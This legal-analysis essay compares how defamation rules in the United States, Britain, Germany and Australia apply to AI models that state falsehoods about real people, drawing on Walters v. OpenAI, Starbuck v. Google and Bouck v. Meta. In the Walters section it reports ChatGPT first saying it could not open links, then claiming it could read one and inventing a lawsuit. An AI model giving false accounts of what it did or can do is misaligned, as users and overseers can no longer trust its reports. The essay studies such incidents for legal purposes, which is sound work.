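# How National Liability Rules Shape Developers' Incentives to Make AI Systems Truthful: The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

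## Publishers, intermediaries and how a model comes to state a falsehood

Defamation is the civil wrong of communicating to someone else a statement that damages a person's or company's reputation; libel is its written form. Defamation law developed around writers and the businesses that printed, sold or carried their work. Since 2023, claimants in several countries have tried to apply it to generative AI models, which compose new text in answer to users' questions and sometimes state falsehoods about real people. The United States, the United Kingdom, the countries of the European Union and Australia have different rules on who is liable for such a falsehood and what the injured person must prove. These differences may give developers different incentives to make their models truthful.

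In a hypothetical case, a small business owner who is choosing an accountant asks a chatbot about one of the candidates by name. The chatbot replies that the candidate was convicted of fraud in 2019, and the owner hires someone else. The candidate has never been charged with a crime, and the web has little about her beyond a directory listing and her practice's own page.

### How the sentence gets made

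A language model first learns, from a very large body of text, which words tend to follow which others. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a probability for every possible continuation of a text, but no separate list of facts. When asked about the accountant, the model builds its reply piece by piece from words that are likely given the question and the reply so far. If her career featured often in the training text, the likely words will mostly be the true ones. If it hardly featured, some words are still more likely than others, and the reply reads just as smoothly even when it is false. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination.

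Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put a floor under how often this happens. They begin with an easier task, which is to sort plausible statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can double as such a sorter, because it gives each statement a probability and one can count everything above a cut-off as "valid". A model that sorts badly must then also write badly:

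error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The δ stands for miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. The fraction is also small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. The remaining term is the sorting error, and a model has no way to sort dates that it never saw and that follow no pattern. Models seldom get a well-known birthday such as Einstein's wrong, but if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

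Unlike with birthdays, a model could usually be right about criminal records by always guessing "no conviction", because most people have none. The theorem therefore fits the made-up details (the year, the charge, the court) better than the accusation itself. Association is a more likely cause of the accusation. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) follows a prompt about a little-known entrepreneur, Elon Ganor, through a model's layers. The attributes in the prompt pull the computation towards a famous person who shares them, and the model answers "Elon Musk". Something similar could happen to the accountant. Newspapers often name accountants because of a trial, so named accountants probably appear next to the word "fraud" more often than the actual rate of fraud in the profession would justify.

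The floor on errors applies only to the pretrained model. Developers then train it further, partly to stop it presenting guesses as fact, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is not inevitable at this stage, since a system can answer "I don't know". They attribute its persistence to how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under such scoring, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. This has some legal relevance, because a developer who pleads that falsehoods are an unavoidable property of the technology is claiming more than the theory supports.

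A model trained to decline when it doesn't know the answer can still state a falsehood. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by now an old and small model, that declines to answer by default. Features that respond to familiar names switch this circuit off. The model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it said that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, as might happen with an accountant who appears in a single directory listing.

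The obvious remedy is to have the system fetch web pages and write its answer from them. This helps, but the system can then merge two people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names from Wikipedia that each belonged to several entries (4.6 on average), retrieved five passages for each name and asked models for a short biography with citations. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football figure's year of death. Each fact had a source, so a standard factuality measure that checks facts one by one scored the paragraph at 100%. When human annotators required all the facts about one apparent person to fit one real person, the scores of the two open models they checked fell by 8% to 16%. ChatGPT mixed people up much less.

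Those models are long obsolete, but the problem persists. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) reports a system that wrongly combined facts about two criminal defendants, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) uses two Michael Jordans, the basketball player and a professor, to show how accurate pages can conflict. In the document collection used in *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), three people share a surname and can be told apart only by a stable identifier, which web pages about private individuals rarely include.

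In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because a Google summary wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender. He later learned that the material came from articles about a man with the same last name, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). He sued Google in Ontario but dropped the case in August 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), so no court will decide who was liable.

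### What the accountant would have to show

The elements of a defamation claim are similar everywhere, even where the rules for each one differ. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers at the firm White & Case, lists the American elements. The claimant must show that a factual statement was untrue and defamatory, that it reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm followed.

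Courts first identify the statement and ask what an ordinary reader would take it to mean. The meaning of "convicted of fraud" is hard to dispute. A developer might still argue that nobody reads a chatbot's output as fact, particularly under a warning that it can make mistakes. The Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* considered that defence.

Publication has a broader meaning in defamation law than in everyday speech, because one reader is enough. The American Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), defines it as communication, intentional or negligent, "to one other than the person defamed". If the accountant had typed in her own name and nobody else had seen the answer, she would have no claim.

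The words must also identify the claimant. A full name and a profession are usually enough, and under English law the writer need not have had her in mind. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper invented a disreputable churchwarden called Artemus Jones, and a real barrister of that name won damages. A model does much the same as that newspaper when it makes up a criminal conviction for a name that barely appears in its training data.

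The next element is harm. England and most of Australia require that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation, whereas most American states let a claimant sue over written defamation without proof of financial loss, subject to constitutional limits. Harm is harder to assess for a chatbot than for a newspaper, which has a circulation figure. The accountant sees only the answer that somebody showed her, and she cannot tell whether other people got the same answer or different ones.

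The countries differ most on fault. English libel law starts from strict liability, as Binns and Edwards (2024) explain in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*. Under strict liability, a developer that published the words and has no defence is liable, however careful it was and whatever it intended. In the United States, a private person such as the accountant must generally prove at least negligence, meaning that the developer did not take the care a reasonable company would have taken. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that it acted out of spite.

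The last two standards depend on the writer's state of mind, and a model has none that a court could examine, so courts need a substitute. Bloomberg Government expects them to ask whether the company was reckless in designing, training or deploying the model, or in leaving a falsehood uncorrected after notice of the particular output. Before the accountant complains, nobody at the developer has heard of her. If she were a politician, her case for actual malice over that period would have to rest on the design of the whole product, which is hard to prove.

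Countries also differ on who must prove whether a statement is true. In England and Australia, the law presumes a defamatory statement false, and the defendant must prove it true. American law largely reverses this; the Supreme Court held in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986) that a claimant suing a media defendant over a matter of public concern must prove falsity. German civil courts apply a rule from the criminal code that puts the burden on whoever spread a defamatory factual claim. The burden hardly matters in the accountant's case, since a search of court records settles the point. It would matter a great deal if the chatbot had accused her of harassing a colleague in private, because in an American court she would have to prove that the harassment did not happen, while in London the developer would have to prove that it did.

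### Publisher or intermediary

Binns and Edwards state that under traditional English defamation law, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. A publisher, in this legal sense, is anyone the law treats as having communicated the statement. Bookshops and newsstands could not read everything on their shelves, so they were liable only if they had reason to know what they were selling. Online services had the same problem at a far greater scale. Legislators in the 1990s feared that full liability for users' posts would wreck the young industry, and that companies would delete lawful speech to stay safe. So they wrote safe harbours for intermediaries, the services that carry, host or find other people's statements.

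In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider", meaning anyone else "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Within its scope the protection is close to total, and the service keeps it even after receiving a complaint. The European Union's hosting exemption, now in article 6 of the Digital Services Act, protects a service that stores information provided by a user only if the service does not know that the content is unlawful, or removes it promptly once it does. Britain kept an earlier version of this exemption after leaving the EU.

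Both rules assume that somebody else supplied the words, but in the accountant's case nobody did. The business owner supplied only a question, and no web page says that the accountant committed fraud. No employee of the developer wrote, read or approved the sentence either, though one would expect a publisher to have done so. Some scholars go further and argue that the output is not expression at all and so cannot carry a defamatory meaning. Binns and Edwards find this hard to reconcile with American cases in which companies won constitutional protection for automated search results as speech. It would be odd if a company could treat the same kind of output as speech when claiming that protection, but deny that it is speech when sued for defamation.

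Courts have disagreed about whether a company publishes what its software produces automatically. An English judge held in 2009 that Google did not publish the snippets its search engine assembled, largely because no human was involved. An Australian court refused to follow him in 2012, because search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them". The Australian reasoning seems the better fit for a chatbot, because its developer has tuned it to write fluently and confidently.

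Merged identities are the harder case because third parties did supply the pieces. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing described Jeffery Battle, a veteran and adjunct professor, and then said he had been sentenced for a terrorism offence. The man sentenced was in fact Jeffrey Leon Battle. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, examined the resulting lawsuit in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*. He pointed out that both halves of the description came from other sites, but that Bing had added the words "However, Battle" to connect them, and that this connection was what made the text libellous. He doubted that Section 230 would cover it, and he took the same view of generated falsehoods in Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

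In December 2024, Binns and Edwards could find no court in Britain, the United States or the EU that had decided whether a language model's provider is a publisher. Courts have since begun to rule, though mostly at early stages. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's claim against Google proceed, on what Claims Journal (2026) describes as ordinary defamation precedents. In September, a federal judge in Illinois let part of another claim against Google proceed, according to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Bot Mutiny is a small site, and no other report of that ruling was found. In Germany, the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction over a Google AI summary that tied two publishing companies to scams (UTS, 2026). *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court treated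 the summary as Google's own words.

| Legal system | Starting fault standard | Who proves truth | Main safe harbour | Any court ruling on model output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At least negligence; actual malice for public figures | Usually the claimant, who must prove falsity | Section 230 | Yes: judgment for OpenAI in *Walters* (2025); claims against Google allowed to proceed (2026) |
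| United Kingdom (England and Wales) | Strict liability | Defendant | Hosting exemption kept from EU law; Defamation Act 1996, section 1, for careful distributors | No |
| European Union (Germany) | None for an injunction; intent or negligence for damages | Defendant, if the factual claim is defamatory | Digital Services Act, article 6 | Yes: temporary injunction in Munich (2026) |
| Australia | Strict liability | Defendant | Innocent dissemination; in several states since 2024, a defence for digital intermediaries | No |

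The European row uses Germany because the EU has no common law of defamation, only a common hosting exemption.

### Refuse, ground or relocate

A developer that wants to reduce this exposure has roughly three options. The first is to make the product refuse, by training the model to decline questions about private individuals or by adding a filter that blocks certain names. Refusing protects the accountant, but it also protects a real fraudster whom the business owner had good reason to ask about.

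It can instead ground the answer by drawing it from retrieved documents and checking it against them. This should work well against an invented conviction, since no document supports one. When an answer merges different people, the check also has to establish that the documents concern the same person. Dick Hanley's biography would have passed any check that looked only for a source for each fact.

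A developer can instead leave the output unchanged and shift its legal risk by choosing where it is based, where it offers the product, or which forum hears complaints. It can make some of these choices through contract terms. In October 2024, according to the law firm BCLP, the federal court in Maryland granted Microsoft's motion to send Battle's case to arbitration, so the court never decided who had published the merged paragraph. But an arbitration clause generally binds only people who accepted the terms, and the accountant may never have used the chatbot.

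## Walters v. OpenAI: disclaimers, fault and Section 230 in the United States

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first lawsuit to accuse an AI developer of defamation over a hallucination. OpenAI won it in May 2025 without a trial, and Google has since relied on the ruling in its own defence.

The claimant, Mark Walters, hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. The false statement about him reached one person, Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com and was then on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl already had the press release and the complaint, and he wanted ChatGPT to summarise the complaint.

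### Two conversations on 3 May 2023

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts from the chat logs that Riehl first pasted in passages from the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then opened a second conversation and supplied only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT described a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. He entered it a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

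Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. When Riehl asked for more, ChatGPT produced the text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, with the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, as the plaintiff.

The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had only Riehl's requests and the text of the link, which contained the foundation's web domain and the word "Complaint". It correctly declined the first time and made up a lawsuit only when he repeated the request. Declining again would have prevented the case.

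Riehl had seen several warnings. He accepted OpenAI's terms of use in January 2023 and again on the day itself, when he bought a subscription. The terms included a warning that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". A similar warning appeared below the text box throughout both conversations. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give answers he called "flat-out fictional".

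Riehl searched the web for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT responded that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. The checking took no more than an hour and a half, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, and Riehl never published the claim. The next day he and Walters tried the same prompts, but neither could reproduce the error.

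The evidence is less clear on how far Riehl believed the story in the meantime. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he "knew something was off" right away. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) quoted other parts of the same deposition, in which Riehl called the text "very convincing" and said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl had also asked his business partner what to do about it.

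### The ruling, ground by ground

Walters sued in June 2023. OpenAI moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back to the Georgia court. OpenAI then asked the Georgia court to dismiss the case, and Judge Tracie Cason refused on 11 January 2024. *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (Cason, 2024) contains no reasons, so it shows only that the claim could proceed to discovery, when the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. OpenAI next asked for summary judgment, which a court grants when the important facts are not really in dispute and the law favours one side. Cason granted it on 19 May 2025, on three grounds.

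The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts about the claimant. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the key passages of the order. Cason asked what a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would have thought. Such a reader had seen the warnings, had met fabrications before, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's knowledge cutoff. She concluded that this reader would not have believed the output without trying to verify it. She added that because Riehl himself did not believe the output, it conveyed no defamatory meaning as a matter of law.

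That last step is open to doubt. A court deciding a motion for summary judgment must view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing it, and Riehl had testified that he suspected Walters. A reader who suspects and then checks may not yet have believed anything, but that looks like a question for a jury.

Walters also disputed that a disclaimer can defeat a libel claim at all. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not", and he cited a Georgia appeal decision, *Smith v. Stewart*, under which calling a book a novel does not protect passages that readers could take as fact. Eugene Volokh had made much the same argument in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an early and influential article on AI libel. He pointed out that a newspaper that accuses a man of a crime cannot escape liability by adding that its report might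 be inaccurate.

Cautious wording had defeated claims in earlier cases, which helped OpenAI, but those cases mostly concerned hedged opinions or predictions about one particular matter, such as a statement that an audit "should prove" fraud. The disclaimer under ChatGPT's text box accompanies every answer, true or false, so it doesn't help a reader decide which ones to doubt. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that as people come to trust AI more, courts will find it harder to hold that a reasonable user does not take the output as fact. If she is right, a developer that makes its model more accurate gradually weakens the defence its disclaimer provides.

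Cason's second ground was fault. To prove even negligence in Georgia, a claimant must show what a careful publisher in the defendant's line of work would have done and that the defendant did less. Walters offered no evidence on either point. OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, testified that all the major models hallucinate and that OpenAI had gone to "great lengths" to reduce the problem, by training on enormous amounts of data and then fine-tuning on human feedback. He also said that no developer could feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers as the model produced them. Walters did not rebut this testimony and argued instead that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would invent facts. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because the company would be liable for every error no matter how much care it took.

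A better-prepared claimant could make a stronger case under the same law. She could ask why the model's output included a claim to have read a link just after disclaiming any ability to open links. She could also propose a specific precaution, such as Volokh's 2023 suggestion that software check whether a quotation in an answer appears in a real source before the user sees it. The invented complaint would have failed that check. Cason's reasoning leaves room for such a claim because it was based largely on missing evidence. Goldman worries instead that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry practice by which courts will judge it, while smaller developers may struggle to keep up.

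Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters had objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation and that ChatGPT had invented it. To show malice, he cited OpenAI's constant warnings to users that its product made mistakes, and a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Walters argued that this proved OpenAI knew it was circulating falsehoods. Cason rejected the argument because malice required awareness that this particular output was probably false, and nobody at OpenAI had known that the output existed.

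Under that rule, a public figure can hardly ever win a claim over a chatbot's first false statement about them. Before the ruling, Clay Calvert, a media-law scholar who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, expected such claims to fail unless someone had already alerted the company to the specific falsehood and it had done nothing (*Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*, 2025). Starbuck alleges that Google was alerted and did nothing, which is one reason the Delaware judge declined to follow *Walters* in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

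The third ground was damages. Walters had testified that he was not claiming to have been harmed, and OpenAI produced text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" from the lawsuit. He argued that the law presumes harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but Cason held that Walters's testimony rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia law required him to ask OpenAI for a correction first and he never had. Walters argued that a request would have been pointless, because Riehl already knew the truth and a company cannot retract in a later chat session what its model wrote in an earlier one.

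The first and third grounds depended heavily on facts about Riehl. He knew Walters well, had the actual complaint and did not repeat the story to anyone as true. The business owner who asked about the accountant had no such knowledge or document, and the accountant can prove damage because she lost a client. Only the general warning would still support the first ground in her case, and Cason did not have to decide whether a warning is enough when the reader believed the text.

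The fault ground would help any developer that can document its efforts, regardless of who read the output. The accountant would need to prove only negligence to recover her actual losses, but she would probably have to pay an expert to explain what the developer should have done differently, which may cost more than the client was worth. Another judge could also disagree with Cason, because a trial court's order does not bind other courts.

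### Section 230

OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked for summary judgment; the only statutes its brief cites are Georgia statutes. Google did not rely on it either when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's claim; it argued about damages, publication and malice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* offers an explanation: a developer that can win on ordinary defamation grounds has little reason to risk a ruling that could deprive it of broader protections.

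The risk is real because the section covers only information "provided by another information content provider". Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* that it therefore excludes new text composed by the company's own program. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, takes a similar view. In remarks reproduced in Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, he said that a service is immune only if it did not contribute to creating or developing the content.

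Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the point in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing or analysing other people's content, and he assumed, at least for the sake of argument, that Section 230 does not protect it. A remark from the bench has no legal force, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

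One reply from defenders of immunity is that a model only remixes what third parties wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail whenever the claimant can show that the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites Volokh's observation that people build their sentences from words and patterns they have met before, yet are still liable for libel. The argument against immunity seems right in Walters's case, because no third party had ever written that he embezzled anything.

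The other reply puts the responsibility on the user. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. This argument has some appeal when a user sets out to obtain a libel, but Riehl asked for a summary of a real document and suggested no accusation against anyone. Miers conceded that the argument would be hard to win in court, and she has since told Reason that generative AI will eventually need a new kind of immunity, designed for text that a model and its user produce together.

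In 2026 a federal court in California considered the question, though in a case about fraud. Scammers had advertised a worthless Chinese penny stock on Facebook and Instagram, and the victims alleged that Meta's own generative tool, Advantage+ Creative, had written some of the advertisements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the decision, *Bouck v. Meta*, of 24 March. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg described an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about 10% weekly returns. The tool added lines of its own, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta". Section 230 would therefore not protect the company if the victims could prove their allegations.

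On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because Section 230 covered the claimants' only allegation, that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements more widely. Together, the rulings limit Section 230 protection to distributing someone else's words, and a chatbot that invents a claim of embezzlement is clearly writing new ones. Quoted material may well remain protected, as the legal experts in Fortune (2025) expect for tools that extract snippets as a search engine does.

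Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it did not know what the advertisements contained because software had reviewed them. He wrote that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim ignorance. This reasoning is in tension with *Walters*, where it counted in OpenAI's favour that no human knew about the output. The contexts differ, since the advertisements were absurd on their face and the claim was for assisting fraud. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, also finds the judge's treatment of machine knowledge superficial. Still, a libel claimant could make the same argument.

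*Bouck* has limited authority. Seeborg was assuming the allegations to be true, and on 11 June 2026 he dismissed the whole case because of the same theory that had defeated Meta's Section 230 defence. If Meta had made the false statements itself, the suit was in substance about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars bringing that as a state-law class action. Some lawyers also think he was wrong about Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, argue that a generative tool works the same way whether its user's purpose is lawful or not, so courts should treat it as neutral, like a tool that suggests keywords.

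An appeal court may not settle the matter soon. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A developer in those states that loses on this defence will usually have to go through the rest of the case before it can appeal. Much of Section 230's value lay in ending lawsuits early and cheaply, so the ruling makes the defence less attractive even to a developer that expects to win in the end.

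Congress could remove the doubt by amending Section 230. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded claims involving generative AI from the section's protection. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a vote that December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Seeborg was still applying the section's original wording in March 2026.

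### Whether a warning is enough

Without Section 230, a developer's incentives in the United States depend mostly on what courts count as a defence under ordinary defamation law. Calvert was doubtful in January 2025, when he wrote that letting a business escape liability gives it no incentive to improve its product. By June he viewed the outcome more favourably. In AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), he argued that Cason's reasoning encourages developers to warn users and to work on reducing errors, because she relied on OpenAI's having done both. The law firm Quinn Emanuel also reads the case as favourable to developers that do both.

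If Judge Cason had accepted that OpenAI's disclaimers proved actual malice, every developer would have had a reason to stop warning users that its model can produce false statements. Users would then have known less about the risk of errors, and the models would have been no more accurate.

The claim that the ruling rewards warnings and error reduction together is weaker. OpenAI needed only one of the three grounds to win. If a warning persuades the court that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, the developer wins, and the court need not consider how hard it worked on accuracy. Goldman concludes that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are sufficient, this kind of litigation is over. Error reduction matters legally only when the warning fails, for instance because the reader reasonably believed the answer. Even then, a developer need only show reasonable care by the standards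 of its industry, so it gains little in court from doing much better than its competitors.

A warning is almost certainly cheaper than reducing errors. The company only has to write a sentence in the terms of use and a line under the text box once. Reducing errors takes training data, human feedback and testing for each new model, and it may mean more refusals, which users dislike. A developer that cared only about defamation claims would therefore warn first and spend only enough on accuracy to look careful compared with its rivals. Developers also have commercial reasons, independent of Cason's ruling, to want accurate models.

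Calvert also argues that a journalist who prints a chatbot's accusation without checking it would be negligent, so the injured person can sue the newspaper with better odds, and journalists will learn to verify. This works when a professional decides whether to publish the output, as Riehl did. The business owner, however, publishes nothing and merely hires a different accountant. If the warning also protects the developer, the accused accountant has nobody to sue.

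## Starbuck and Wolf River Electric against Google: what changes after notice

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, first complained to Google 22 months before he sued, whereas Mark Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. Starbuck's complaint gave Google what lawyers call notice, a message telling a company that a particular output is false or unlawful. Notice matters most to public figures, who must prove actual malice, because a company that has received it can no longer argue that nobody there had heard of the falsehood.

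### Twenty-two months of complaints

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware ruling that let Starbuck's claim proceed, Judge Meghan Adams took the following events from his complaint, which a court must treat as true at this stage. In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. On 13 December he posted about it on X, tagged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and asked for a correction. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day, and they exchanged emails. In February 2024 Google combined Bard with its newer product, Gemini, and Starbuck posted again. On 24 February Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned the day before.

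The complaint gives few dates after that until 31 July and 12 August 2025, when Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department. He then sued over 22 outputs that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October. Five date from 14 August, including a claim that he had been accused of raping a minor. Four put him in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others gave him a criminal record and a nonexistent ex-wife, and in the last one he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true. Starbuck isn't suing over Bard's outputs and uses them only as evidence of what Google knew, although Claims Journal presented the ruling as one about Bard.

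According to Particle News's summary, Google replied publicly that most of the examples came from Bard errors it had addressed in 2023, and that it could not reproduce many of the others in its consumer products. It also pointed out that one of the tools, Gemma, is an open model, which anyone can download and run.

### A low bar

Google asked the court to dismiss the case in November 2025. To defeat the motion, Starbuck needed only to state a claim on which recovery was "reasonably conceivable". Delaware's Supreme Court has described that standard as close to mere possibility, whereas federal courts require a claim to be plausible. Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether it can. Her ruling of 24 July 2026 allows the case to go on to discovery, but it does not decide whether Google libelled Starbuck. No later ruling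 had been reported by early December.

Google first objected that Starbuck had not identified anyone who read the outputs. He had described a woman who asked him about assault allegations after a member of her mothers' group pulled up a Google AI biography of him, and a stranger who believed he had joined the riot. He also relied on an output from one of Google's tools, which said that the tool had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a tool that, by his own account, routinely produced falsehoods about him. Adams accepted the number anyway, because it was at least possible that the tool tracked its users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated. She then inferred that some of those users had received some of the 22 outputs.

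The figure is very probably another hallucination. A model has no access to usage records unless the developer connects it to them, and an exact seven-digit number is the kind of detail that models make up. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), Eugene Volokh called such chatbot "admissions" red herrings that are not even evidence of the facts. Without the number, Starbuck would depend on people who can testify to what they read. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two he described would probably have to be named and questioned. Google has also argued that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the outputs, according to Mind Matters (2025). If nobody else saw those outputs, claims based on them fail for lack of publication. People who test a chatbot for falsehoods about themselves will often collect evidence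 with this weakness.

Google also relied on its disclaimers and on *Walters*. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled after discovery and had evidence of what the reader had seen, while she did not know what Google's warnings said or who had seen them. She added that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief would not have helped OpenAI in Delaware. It remains open whether a warning can stop a reasonable reader from taking the output as fact.

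Google also argued, unsuccessfully, that Tennessee law applied and does not presume harm. Adams found that emotional distress is enough to show harm in Tennessee, and Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family.

A ruling like this helps a claimant even if he would lose at trial, because discovery is expensive and can embarrass the defendant. Starbuck had already sued Meta in 2025, after its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. According to Fortune, he learned of the false statement in August 2024, when a Harley-Davidson dealership posted a screenshot of it. The parties settled in August 2025, before any court ruled on the claim, and Starbuck later advised Meta on AI. In the view of PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, he was using the same strategy of legal pressure against Google. The settlement is not a precedent,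 and it does not show that Meta expected to lose.

### Whose knowledge counts

Actual malice is a state of mind, and under Delaware precedent the claimant must show that it can be "brought home" to whoever was responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, that would be the reporter or editor who handled the story. Google has thousands of employees, but none of them handles an individual chatbot answer, so the court has to decide whose state of mind counts.

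Adams said it would be enough if the letters named the same accusations as the lawsuit and reached the people who police the outputs, and those people could have corrected the accusations but did not. Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers, not engineers, but Adams was not convinced that the lawyers fell outside the responsible group, since managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort". Google also complained that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding authority that required him to do so at this stage.

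At trial Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, and the letters may be weaker evidence than they seem. The court has not seen them. Both predate all 22 outputs, so they could have named an accusation only if Google's tools had already produced it by mid-August. That may well be true of the riot accusation, but it is less likely for the shooting accusation, which appears in Starbuck's list only on 17 October, nine weeks after the second letter.

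The court may therefore have to decide how specific notice must be. On a narrow view, a letter about one falsehood gives Google knowledge of that falsehood only, so Google would be at risk for repeating it but would have had no notice of any new crime its tools invented. On a broad view, a company that has been told several times that its tools invent crimes for the same man is reckless if it lets them keep answering questions about him. Developers would have reason to suppress individual accusations under the narrow view, while under the broad view their safest policy would be to refuse questions about anyone who has complained more than once. Volokh's reading of the complaint is compatible with both views. He thought that continuing to publish the false statements after Google's executives and lawyers knew of them might show actual malice, and stressed that the relevant knowledge is the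 company's and not the model's.

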